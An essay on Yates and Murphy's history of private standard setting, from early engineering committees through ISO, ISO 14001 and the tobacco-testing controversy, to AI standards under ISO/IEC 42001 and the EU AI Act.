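# Yates and Murphy's history of private standard setting as a precedent for AI standards

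## The book's argument and the rise of private standards bodies, 1880s to 1946

A technical standard is a written specification for making, testing, measuring or naming something, so that one party's work fits with another's. Screw threads, paper sizes, shipping containers and web pages all follow standards. Committees of engineers convened by private organisations write most standards, though most people assume that governments do. The best known of these organisations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Governments now look to these two and their European counterparts for standards on artificial intelligence, so it helps to know how these bodies gained their authority.

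*Engineering Rules* (2019) is a history of private standards bodies by JoAnne Yates, a business historian at MIT, and Craig Murphy, a political scientist at Wellesley College. They argue that committees of engineers supplied useful standards much sooner than the market would have, and in fields where governments were rarely willing to act. They drew on archives on three continents, interviews, and first-hand observation of recent web standard setting. They divide the story into three waves, which Eastwood dates in *Engineering standards have long supported the world economy*. The first wave ran from the 1880s to the Second World War and produced the national bodies. The second lasted until the late 1980s and served a growing global market. The third began with the internet, and in it the same kind of committee also took up environmental and social aims.

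In an interview with Prentice, *JoAnne Yates on her book, Engineering Rules*, Yates defines an industrial standard as a document that names the organisation that made it, the things it covers and the specifications a product must meet to comply. The book does not cover physical standards, such as the metal object that once defined the kilogram. It is mainly about voluntary consensus standards rather than rules with legal force. Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

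In the same interview Yates placed these documents on a continuum. At one end, a government mandates the standard. At the other, firms compete in the market until one firm's standard wins, as VHS did against Betamax in video recording. These contests are long and costly. Private committees work in the wide range between the two ends. Yates says their process is imperfect but better than both alternatives for many kinds of standards, "particularly interoperability standards", which let different makers' products work together. Yates and Murphy ask at the outset why governments don't simply set all the rules. Their answer, as summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and Public Governance* (2019), is that even a well-functioning government can't supply all the coordination needed.

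### Who may sit on the committee

The first standardisers worked through engineering societies. In the 1860s William Sellers, a mechanical engineer, campaigned for a single screw thread across American machine shops. MIT News credits much of his success to two large customers that took up the idea, the US Navy and the Pennsylvania Railroad. Other societies formed their own standards committees, and a dispute soon arose over who should sit on them.

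In *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, Yates and Murphy describe a dispute among engineers over whether firms' employees should help set standards. Some thought that a man employed by a steelmaker would serve the steelmaker's interests. Others believed that only engineers of the highest reputation would do this work, and that they would be fair whoever paid them. A third group argued, more practically, that manufacturers would not voluntarily adopt a standard that their own people had no hand in writing. This third view prevailed, on the condition that both makers and buyers were represented. Johann Bauschinger, a Munich professor whose conferences on testing building materials grew into an international association in 1895, wanted this balance so that neither side would dominate.

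Steel rails tested the idea almost immediately. The association's American section added so many steelmakers to its committee on iron and steel that critics called the result a lenient manufacturers' specification. William Webster, who chaired the committee, needed the steelmakers to put the specification into practice, and they came to the meetings while the other engineers were too busy. In 1902 the section broke away as the American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM) under Charles Dudley, a railroad chemist and therefore on the buyers' side. ASTM's rules barred producers from outnumbering buyers and independent experts together. This addressed the complaint about numbers but did less to get busy engineers to attend.

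In Britain, meanwhile, engineering societies had been setting standards separately. To address this, several of them founded the Engineering Standards Committee, now the British Standards Institution (BSI), in 1901. It was the first national standards body, where engineers, firms and associations from many industries could work together, and other countries copied it. One of its secretaries, a young electrical engineer named Charles Le Maistre, went on to help found nearly every organisation described below.

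### The IEC, 1906

Electrical engineers and scientists had been meeting at international congresses since 1881 to settle units of measurement, and in 1904 a congress in St Louis called for a permanent commission. Yates and Murphy (2007) describe two responses in *Coordinating International Standards*. Scientists from a handful of national laboratories continued working on the units among themselves. They agreed quickly by excluding everyone else, and left no lasting organisation. Engineers with commercial interests, led by the British electrical society, set up the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

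Thirty-three delegates from 13 countries met at the Hotel Cecil in London in June 1906. Alexander Siemens, who ran the British arm of the German company, chaired the meeting, and Japan sent Ichisuke Fujioka, the founder of Toshiba. With industrialists like these present, a major concern was, unsurprisingly, to get manufacturers onto the committee that each country would form.

The organisers had circulated draft rules, and delegates arrived with amendments. C. O. Mailloux, an American, thought it unwise to adopt the rules all at once, and proposed that a subcommittee with one member from each country go through them clause by clause and report back. The delegates agreed immediately. The subcommittee was small enough to reach decisions that the full meeting could not, and no country could complain afterwards because each had a member in it. By 1911 the IEC's agenda had become too large for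 its plenary meetings, so it gave the detailed work to technical committees, the groups of experts that still draft standards.

The subcommittee also set the voting rules, which gave each country one vote, whatever its size. A country's technical societies formed its committee, and the government appointed one only where no such society existed. The IEC published a decision as its own only if the vote was unanimous, so it did not endorse anything a country had voted against. After a split vote, it published the names of the countries on each side.

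The IEC's early success may owe less to these rules than the archival story suggests. *The International Electrotechnical Commission* (2023), a study of how that body has survived for 115 years, offers another explanation, based on the economics of the field. Electrical technology was new and growing fast, so a common standard opened up many profitable opportunities and closed off few. Game theory calls this a coordination game. Everyone gains a lot from agreeing on a standard, and it matters relatively little which one they choose, so consensus comes easily. The two explanations are compatible, but if the second accounts for much of the IEC's success, its procedures were first tested under easy conditions.

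### The American committee, 1918

In 1918, four American engineering societies and ASTM founded the American Engineering Standards Committee, which later became the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). They invited the Navy, War and Commerce Departments to join. In their draft constitution, the founders complained that many bodies were already issuing standards without a uniform procedure and often without consulting everyone concerned. They proposed a general version of the balance rule. Every committee for a commercial standard would include producers, buyers and "general interests" such as independent engineers and teachers, and no group could hold a majority. Members of committees for scientific standards would be chosen only for their personal qualifications. A year later, the founders limited the parent body to approving the standards that the committees produced.

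"Consumers" in this rule meant companies that bought goods; households were included much later. The American practice was still early. *Globalizing Standardization* (Murphy, 2013) reports that in national bodies generally, a product's designers at first did the work alone, and that including both manufacturers and major purchasers became common only by the middle of the twentieth century.

The founders then disagreed about the new body's role and membership. Samuel Stratton, who directed the government's National Bureau of Standards, wanted the Bureau to set the nation's standards with the engineers as its advisers. Comfort Adams, the Harvard professor who was chairman, wanted to admit every trade association and firm with a stake, about a thousand members by his estimate. A colleague objected that a body of that size could never reach a decision. Most of the others preferred to add a few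 like-minded societies slowly.

Adams's side prevailed, in large part because the committee was always short of funds. In 1921 it asked the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, for help and was told that industry ought to do the work. The committee's secretary, Paul Agnew, returned from Europe and reported that national bodies there were funded by dues from member firms and trade associations. Inclusive membership therefore funded the American body and later gave it much of its legitimacy.

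### ISA and the inch, 1926

No organization yet covered international standards across all industries. In the mid-1920s, Le Maistre drafted an ambitious plan for one, with a secretariat that would publish standards in English and French and in both inches and metric units. The Americans thought he emphasized making international standards too much and exchanging national ones too little, and they got the draft changed. As a result, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), founded in 1926, had committees mainly to exchange information.

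ISA introduced the useful practice of giving each committee's secretariat, its administrative work, to the national body of one country, which spread the labour without a large central staff. Its members remained divided over units of measurement. Canada, Britain and the United States used inches and the other members used metric units, so ISA set up separate inch and metric committees for screw threads. Britain and America never took a full part. The American body joined on 16 October 1929, less than two weeks before the stock market crash, and the collapse of world trade prevented most of what ISA might have achieved. ISA still produced a few lasting standards, including an agreed ratio between the inch and the millimetre, the position of the soundtrack on cinema film and the A4 sheet.

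ISA's statutes became a problem during the Second World War because its officers held their posts only until the next general meeting, due within three years of the one in 1939. No meeting took place, so by 1942 nobody clearly had the authority to act for ISA. The IEC's looser rules let its general secretary, Le Maistre, stay in office until a meeting after the war could confirm him, and the IEC survived.

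### From a wartime committee to ISO, 1944 to 1946

The Allies needed common standards more than ever. *The Economist* estimated that the differences between British and American screw threads cost at least £25 million over the war. British, Canadian and American standardisers began planning a joint committee in 1943, and the United Nations Standards Coordinating Committee opened on 1 July 1944 with offices in London and New York. Its members disagreed about whether it was an emergency agency or the start of a permanent one, and they compromised by limiting it to two years. It could encourage agreement but could not issue standards. The Americans also insisted that its work follow their ordinary consensus procedure instead of their faster wartime one. The committee came too late to help win the war. In May 1945 the American body had only just agreed to several projects, including one on shellac.

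It was mainly useful as a place to plan its successor. Delegates met in New York in October 1945, in Paris the following summer and in London in October 1946. Yates and Murphy's 2007 paper uses the minutes to trace the delegates' arguments.

The hardest question was how much power the new organisation should have. Percy Good, the lead British delegate, held that only national bodies could establish standards and that the organisation should just report who had accepted which ones. His reasons became clearer when a Chinese delegate raised the question of metric and English units, and Good replied that Britain would not take part in any discussion of it. The delegates worked around his objections in stages. Technical committees would do the work, and a national body would run the secretariat of each. Yates and Murphy write that this arrangement preserved "the fiction that only national bodies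 established standards". The organisation could then publish recommendations for international standards as long as no member body objected, a slightly weaker requirement than the IEC's unanimous vote. By the London meeting, the organisation's name no longer included the word "coordinating".

Other disputes ended in similar bargains:

- **Membership.** Harold Osborne, the American in the chair at New York, thought it unfair to shut out countries that had no standards body. He lost, and only national bodies could join.
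- **The IEC.** It came in as the electrical division and kept its name and its technical independence.
- **Language.** The Soviet delegates wanted Russian on a par with English and French. They got it as an official language, and undertook to do the translating themselves.
- **The council.** The Soviet side also asked for five permanent seats, as in the UN. It settled for five members who would stay for the first five years before rotating like the rest.
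- **The seat.** Geneva beat Montreal by one vote.

ISA's old secretary, a Swiss engineer named Huber-Ruf, nearly upset the arrangement by insisting that he still held office and should direct the new organisation. The London delegates dropped ISA as a co-sponsor of the conference and continued without him.

Twenty-five countries took part in the London talks. When ISO's constitution reached the American body for ratification, members found more faults the longer they studied it. Osborne wrote that the document, "though imperfect", would do as a start, and the board ratified it on 22 November 1946, before any other country did. ISO dates its formal beginning to 23 February 1947, when it had 67 technical committees. The Soviet Union stayed in the ISO talks, though it left those on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the same years.

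### How a draft becomes a standard

The resulting procedure has changed very little. Someone proposes a standard, and in the IEC today the project goes ahead if a simple majority of the countries active in the relevant committee vote for it and at least four of them commit to the work. Experts write a draft, the committee votes on it, and members send in objections. The experts then revise the draft and the committee votes again. In the late stages, a draft needs a large supermajority.

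Yates's best example is a committee on electromagnetic compatibility, which means keeping electrical devices from interfering with one another. She found notebooks containing all its ballots. To update a single standard, the members voted on eleven successive drafts, and the eleventh went through four ballots, each with minor changes. After every ballot, the chair and two colleagues listed every objection in a table, with a proposed way to meet each one. The committee had to give every objector a considered reply. Consensus in standard setting means general agreement reached through this process. Yates told Prentice that it takes well over 51 per cent but not necessarily everyone, though chairs try to get as close to unanimity as they can.

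The process is slow, but the repetition has a purpose. Adoption is voluntary, so a firm can always ignore the standard. It has less reason to do so if its engineer has had an answer to each complaint.

Each country has one vote at ISO, as at the IEC. The national body normally picks the delegation, and a country may join any committee if it can afford to send people. Yates thinks this is why developing countries trust ISO more than many other international organisations. Americans like the arrangement less. Strauss, in his review *Engineering Rules*, relays the usual complaint that the United States has one vote while the members of the European Union have one each. He adds that the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found less bloc voting than the complaint implies. In their account, European firms do better mainly because their national bodies fit the international system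 more closely, and American firms with European subsidiaries do almost as well.

### Why outsiders accepted it, and what the engineers wanted

None of these bodies could compel anyone to follow its standards, and the book attributes their authority partly to their procedure. Committee members knew the subject, and in the early decades firms sent engineers senior enough to compromise. Balanced membership reassured buyers that makers had not written the rules for themselves. Yates and Murphy say in *The unsung heroes of global technology?* that firms were willing to adopt the standards because engineers representing them had helped to write them. According to Eastwood, governments were glad to leave the hard bargaining to others and could still enforce the resulting standards if they chose.

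The more distinctive part of the answer is the standardisers' conviction. Murphy describes them as a social movement, which is roughly what they called themselves. They believed that universal standards would make industry efficient, and that efficiency would bring prosperity and peace. They also thought a committee of experts was a better way to make rules than the state or the market. The American minutes from 1919 support this description. Adams warned his colleagues that the country might face a Bolshevik movement without the productivity that standards would bring. A few months later, Le Maistre told them that uniting the engineers of the English-speaking world would be among "the greatest helps towards the peace of the world".

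Twelve scholars, most of them lawyers, discussed the book in an online symposium that opened with the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Introduction to Book Symposium*. In his review *Engineering Rules*, Contreras thought the book was strongest on the early history, but other reviewers questioned its account of the engineers' motives. Büthe's *Engineers as Visionaries?* challenged the introduction's description of private standard setting as "an entirely different realm with a very different logic" from commerce and politics. In what he admits was an unscientific sample of engineering colleagues in Munich, about half saw standards mainly as a constraint and wanted nothing to do with setting them. Those who had served on committees told him that young engineers arrive expecting a technical exercise and often leave in frustration when they meet commercial interests, coalition building and clashes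 of personality. Büthe also noted that the book's conclusion makes a more cautious claim, that neither the market nor a struggle for power explains everything. Strauss, more bluntly, saw "some of the characteristics of hagiography" in the book and thought it lacked cases where self-interest, sometimes tied to a patent, had corrupted the process.

Büthe seems to be right about motives, and Yates and Murphy's own archival evidence supports him. Good was protecting the British inch, and the American committee opened its membership partly because it was short of money. But the rules did not depend on pure motives. Murphy writes in an abstract, also titled *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, that the process was designed on the assumption that engineers would be fair, but with balanced committees in case they weren't. Büthe ends close to this position, concluding from the book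 that real cooperation is possible despite strong commercial interests, provided that participants have at least some belief in a public interest.

Yates and Murphy, in *The Authors Respond*, conceded much of the charge. They knew the critical literature on power in standard setting and deliberately took an optimistic view, studying "power to do", what people can achieve together, more than "power over", what some can impose on others. They pointed out that the book does include unadmirable characters, such as Huber-Ruf, whom they describe as a Nazi sympathiser. They also agreed with another contributor, Justus Baron, that nobody can yet weigh public spirit against self-interest across the whole system. That would take records from a large sample of the tens of thousands of committees that have met over the past 120 years, and very few researchers have studied even one from the inside.

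## How private standards spread after 1946 and where they fell short

ISO spent its first decades on industrial products, and the shipping container is its best-known success. In the 1950s American shipping lines and railways used boxes with different lengths and corner fittings, so one company's crane often couldn't lift another's box. ISO set up a technical committee on containers in 1961, and over the rest of the decade its members agreed on one corner fitting and a few standard lengths, including the 20-foot and 40-foot boxes now used everywhere. Patents could have blocked the fitting, but Sea-Land, which had pioneered container shipping, let the whole industry use its corner design without royalties. Murphy counts cheap container shipping among the conditions that made global supply chains possible.

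Efforts to agree on a single standard for colour television failed. By the mid-1960s the United States, France and West Germany each had their own incompatible system. Delegates to an intergovernmental radio committee met in Vienna in 1965 and in Oslo in 1966 but could not agree on one for Europe. France and the Soviet Union stayed with the French system, while most of Western Europe took the German one. Yates and Murphy blame the failure of both the private and the intergovernmental talks on governments that backed national champions in an emerging technology.

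The difference probably lies in who gained from compatibility. A container is worth more when more ports can lift it, so Sea-Land had a commercial reason to give its patent away. Television sets mostly stay in one country, and a national system helped keep foreign sets out of the home market. Good committee procedure does little to produce a common standard when a government sees an advantage in incompatibility.

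### The internet's committees

ISO did badly in computer networking too. From the late 1970s, its committees drafted a full set of network standards, Open Systems Interconnection, largely before anyone had built products that used them. Meanwhile, other engineers were running the internet on their own protocols. Yates and Murphy are scathing about the committee members who kept writing "anticipatory standards for an Internet that was already functioning".

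The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet engineers' own body since 1986, departed from ISO's model. Anyone may attend its meetings or join the discussion online. People take part as individuals, so there are no national delegations or national votes. Its documents are free, whereas ISO and the national bodies sell theirs. Yates told Prentice that the older bodies had not valued transparency and that the IETF was "pretty radical" in this respect. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994 to set web standards, also publishes for free and has no national votes. But its members are mostly organisations that pay fees, with the lowest rates for under-represented groups.

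Although the IETF is open, only technical experts are listened to there, and a company such as Microsoft can send a huge delegation. Yates says that Americans and Europeans who speak English well dominate the IETF, and that efforts to change this have been slow. At ISO, where countries vote, a small country at least has a formal say, if it can afford to use it.

Some reviewers thought the book covered this period too thinly. Contreras complained that it jumps from a long chapter on electromagnetic compatibility straight to the internet and almost completely omits the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which he considers perhaps the most influential standards body now operating. It also describes W3C's 2003 royalty-free patent policy without discussing the industry-wide patent disputes that prompted it. His deeper objection is that studying a few central organisations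 can explain standard setting up to about 1950, but by the late twentieth century the work had spread across so many bodies that a handful of case studies can mislead.

Yates and Murphy allowed that he may be right about ETSI. They were less convinced that they should have described the wider economic and technological changes, which they said would take more than one book. They chose to study a few committees closely, including five years of a W3C group on web cryptography, because they think most questions about the system need evidence at that level. That is a fair defence, but their choice makes the later chapters weaker support for general claims than the earlier ones.

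### From quality to social responsibility

In 1987 ISO published the first of the ISO 9000 series, on quality management. These were management system standards, which describe how an organisation should run a process, not how its product should perform. A firm that adopts ISO 9000 documents and monitors what it does, and uses the results to satisfy its customers better. An outside auditor certifies that the firm has done so. Certification became a very lucrative business for many national bodies.

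The series spread because buyers wanted reassurance about suppliers they didn't know. Murphy reports that most firms adopt it to increase sales, especially in less industrialised countries. Even Japanese firms whose own quality systems were much better obtained certificates to satisfy foreign customers.

ISO applied the same method to the environment with the ISO 14000 series in 1996. A site earns a certificate under the series' main standard, ISO 14001, by reviewing its environmental practices, writing an action plan, assigning responsibility inside the organisation and planning how to correct problems. By 2010 most of the certified organisations were in East Asia, and China alone had almost a quarter.

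ISO 26000, on social responsibility, followed in 2010 after seven years of negotiation. It covers human rights and labour as well as the environment. The push for it came largely from national standards bodies in fast-growing economies, and the Brazilian body shared the committee's secretariat with the Swedish one. The negotiations were the first ISO process to admit non-governmental groups other than consumer organisations. But ISO 26000 offers only guidance, and ISO has not approved any system for checking whether anyone follows it.

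In a 2013 article, Murphy tries to explain why developing countries welcomed ISO into these political subjects even though they were under-represented in most of its work. Part of his answer is that in the 1950s the United Nations helped set up engineering schools and national standards bodies across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Olle Sturén, a young Swedish engineer, was one of the UN's advisers in Turkey in 1954. He later became ISO's longest-serving chief executive, travelled constantly to developing countries and in 1972 put the head of Ghana's standards body in charge of a programme to assist others. ISO 9000 then gave firms in these countries a commercial reason to take part.

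The alternatives to ISO were also worse for developing countries. Campaign groups in Europe and North America had written most of the other social and environmental codes, and suppliers in poorer countries felt the codes had been forced on them. In a survey of participants in a 2004 meeting on ISO 26000, people from developing countries said that with ISO they "can at least influence the standard".

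This influence was often slight. About 50 of ISO's roughly 160 national members, mostly from developing countries, belonged to categories that allow little active participation, and the survey did not reach them. In *Health, Development, and the International Standardization Process*, the health law scholar Sam Halabi reports that when the committee voted in Oslo in June 1995 to advance the draft of ISO 14001, 92 per cent of developed countries were present and voting, against 17 per cent of developing ones. He thinks this is why the standard doesn't reflect problems such as desertification and loss of habitat. Yates and Murphy replied that ISO's social standards are nonetheless more legitimate in the developing world than those of most competitors, which often have no members from there. They added that this comparison will mean less and less unless ISO's own record improves.

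### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Large customers are the most common source of pressure to adopt private standards. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. A supplier can legally refuse, but it then loses the customer.

A World Trade Organization agreement in force since 1995 also generally requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that writes a different rule may have to show that it is not a trade barrier.

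In American lawsuits over defective products or pollution, courts can treat a private standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. Halabi notes that a company's compliance with ISO standards can also affect whether federal authorities prosecute it after an industrial accident, and how large a fine they seek.

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which an American government regulation makes a private standard binding by naming it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to use private standards instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. In The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese plots the share of federal rules with incorporation-by-reference language from 1979 to 2016. The share rose after the act, but it was already rising before, so the act may not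 be the cause. These rules are still a tiny fraction of the total.

When a government incorporates a private standard into law, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires, because standards bodies own the copyright in their documents and charge for them. Yates and Murphy agree that this is "hardly democratic", but say the traditional bodies could not survive without the income. They suggest that governments could fund the committees instead, as the US government did in the Second World War, or that the bodies could give standards away and charge for membership, as W3C does. The second option gives paying members more influence.

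### What ISO 14001 changed

ISO 14001 is the best test of whether a voluntary standard can change behavior, because researchers can compare certified sites with others. There is reason to doubt that it would, since a site can keep its certificate without showing that it obeys environmental law any better, and the scheme has no evident way to punish members who ignore its requirements.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured noncompliance as the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance. Because certified facilities may have differed from the rest to begin with, they used a two-step model. The first step estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, given its size,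 emissions, inspections, earlier compliance and surroundings. The second compared the compliance of certified and uncertified facilities, adjusting for that likelihood and for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996.

In this model, certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4. Potoski and Prakash describe this reduction as about 7 per cent, or 25 days a year. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time on average and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year.

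Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done considerably worse than average. This is plausible because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. But the adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash found an effect in the same direction with several other models, and they acknowledge the limits of an observational study. Coglianese reads their work as showing "only the slightest improvements", while Murphy concluded from the evidence up to 2005 that certified firms complied more fully and polluted less.

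The evidence on whether certification reduces pollution, as distinct from improving compliance with the law, is mixed. *Covenants with weak swords*, a related study of over 3,000 American facilities, found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu found that among makers of transport equipment, toxic releases on site fell only for the top 10 per cent of polluters. Releases off site did not fall.

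Comparisons between countries show small effects. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) used data on 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and found that a 1 per cent rise in certificates was associated with 0.064 per cent less sulphur dioxide, so a doubling would be associated with roughly 4 per cent less. Potoski and Prakash found no significant effect on water pollution, which they had expected to respond less because it is less visible.

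More recent work is more favourable. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) links wider adoption to lower energy intensity and lower greenhouse gas emissions. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, publicised preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada on 83 countries, in which 1 per cent more certificates were associated with 0.14 per cent lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. The figure is a correlation, and both standards organisations have an interest in the result.

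Yates and Murphy cautiously conclude from the wider literature that private environmental and social standards tend to achieve something only when they work alongside well-policed government regulation. The compliance study fits this view, since all its facilities were subject to federal law and those that received more inspections were more likely to join ISO 14001. Potoski and Prakash say they don't claim the standard would still work if the mandatory rules were weaker.

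By contrast, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, an analysis of 159 countries over the same years, found that certification reduced sulphur dioxide only where environmental regulation was less stringent. Perhaps strict laws had already forced the cuts that a management system would otherwise bring about. If so, "only" is too strong, at least for this pollutant. The result still gives little support to replacing regulation with certificates, because less stringent regulation is not the same as none, and the study found no effect on water pollution under either stringent or less stringent regulation.

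### The tobacco committee and the missing public

Nina Mendelson, a law professor at Michigan, thinks the main trouble is that committees now try to answer questions of values as well as engineering. In *Engineer Rulers?*, she recounts that fire crews who came to help Baltimore in 1904 found that their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants, a problem engineers are well suited to fix. But how much to spend on preventing a rare, devastating accident depends partly on values, and the people at risk should have a say in it. Taking part costs money, though, standards bodies depend on paying members, and consumers and neighbours are seldom present. She also worries that a voluntary standard can weaken the push for more serious reform.

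Yates and Murphy accept that every generation of standards bodies has had limited success in dealing with exclusion. They suggest that early democratic theorists who favoured this kind of standard setting might have said that having competent experts represent every affected group on the committee from the start is usually better than taking public comments after the drafting. Yates and Murphy also think critics pay too little attention to power outside the committee. Global companies want access to the American, Chinese and European markets, so the views of those governments matter even when nobody represents them on the committee.

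The ISO committee on tobacco is the clearest case of capture, meaning control of a rule-making body by the industry it affects. Its standards include the method for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes the traditional version, in which a machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. These holes stay open on the machine, but smokers cover them with their lips and fingers.

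Most of the people involved in the committee's work represented the tobacco industry. Halabi reports that 52 people attended its 1995 plenary meeting and that only seven identified themselves as representing a national standards body. The science came from CORESTA, a research organisation of industry chemists. In a 1993 letter that became public through American litigation, a Philip Morris employee put the committee at about 80 per cent industry. He advised doing all the technical work inside CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. (Halabi blames a standard numbered ISO 11454, but its title refers to nicotine in air. Other ISO standards contain the smoking-machine method.)

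The tobacco companies cared about accuracy when a competitor gained from the error. In the 1980s Philip Morris objected to Barclay, a British American Tobacco brand that measured 1 milligram of tar on the testing machine but about 5 when the channels in its filter were blocked. In 1989 the two companies agreed to develop a new test for that design and to keep the existing test for conventional cigarettes. Competition between the producers did not help smokers, because both companies' conventional brands misled them in the same way.

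Manufacturers used the low readings to sell "light" and "mild" cigarettes as less harmful, which Halabi calls one of the deadliest frauds ever committed on consumers. The method also helped them with regulators. When European governments planned a 15-milligram limit on tar, Philip Morris led an effort to harmonise the test. According to another internal memo from 1993, Marlboro's reading in Europe fell from about 15.5 to 14.5 milligrams with no change to the cigarette.

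Yates and Murphy accept that the industry captured this committee, but say that capture doesn't fully explain what went wrong. They ask whether anyone had appointed members to represent the public, whether those members were incompetent or captured too, and whether governments and the World Health Organization had failed in their oversight. Governments bear some of the blame. EU law still bases its limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide on the ISO method, though health groups had warned legislators against it by 2001. ISO has since published a more intense method, with larger and more frequent puffs and all the holes blocked, but the EU limits don't use it.

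A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged this in 2018. That year, the national public health institute tested cigarettes with the holes covered and found tar at up to 26 times the official norm, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022). The campaign site TabakNee, in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), gives an average of two to three times the machine reading.

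In its first ruling, in February 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ISO method bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published it in its Official Journal (press release *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). A Rotterdam court then held that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of the holes that smokers cover. The Dutch authorities appealed, and the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* lists Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco companies on their side.

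The second ruling went against the foundation. According to the Court's summary, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation had seen the ISO standards, so it could not demand a different method just because the EU had not published them. The Court also held that the public must have free access to standards of this kind, and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European standards organisations, welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect their copyright protection. The case then returned to a Dutch appeals tribunal, and the campaigners asked the European Commission to change the method when it revises the directive.

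## AI standards at ISO, IEC and the European bodies, 2017 to 2026

ISO and IEC took up artificial intelligence in 2017, when their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, created a subcommittee, SC 42. It follows ISO's usual committee rules, and ANSI, the American national standards body, runs its secretariat. Wael William Diab of the Chinese technology company Huawei chaired its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. Dozens of countries now take part.

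SC 42 has published more than thirty documents. Some define basic terms, such as ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). Others give guidance on management, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on handling risk and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how a system may affect people. The technical documents mostly explain how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, covers measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality. Neither sets a score that a system has to reach. Agreement on how to measure is probably easier to get than agreement on a required score, because countries and firms can share a method while disagreeing about what result is acceptable.

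### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. It is a management system standard, modelled on ISO 9000, for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation decides which of its activities to cover, adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and assesses its risks. It also has to consider how its systems might affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It then audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects the problems it finds.

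Outside auditing firms issue the certificates, since ISO doesn't certify anyone. The auditors read records, interview staff and check that the organisation does what its documents describe. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company had a working procedure for managing AI, within the scope it chose, when the auditors visited.

A buyer learns little from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about how a particular model behaves. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model must pass. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two firms could hold the same certificate even though one sells a system that the other would have held back. An ISO 14001 certificate likewise doesn't show what environmental results a company has achieved.

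### From the AI Act to a European standard

The EU can give a standard more legal weight than ISO can. Since 1985 many of its product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act of 2024 borrows this method from product safety, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, whereas the EU's earlier digital laws, such as its data protection regulation, did not use it.

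The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. The wording is general. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Article 17 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) to have a quality management system, and lists what this must include. A provider could work out its own way of meeting these articles, but would then have to persuade the authorities that its method was good enough.

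Harmonised standards are meant to spare it the trouble. The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which for AI went to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the request covers:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
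- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules

JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national bodies. JTC 21's Working Group 2 drafted the quality management standard, EN 18286, which is the only one so far to have completed the process. The group's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small firms and receives EU funding.

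ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, already existed, and CEN can adopt ISO standards in full. The European Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit. But in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and found it unsuitable. The standard and the Act differ in their overall objective and in what they mean by "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management standard usually means uncertainty about whether the organisation will achieve its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company could manage the risk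 to its own objectives well by buying insurance, but this would not help a job applicant whom its software wrongly rejected.

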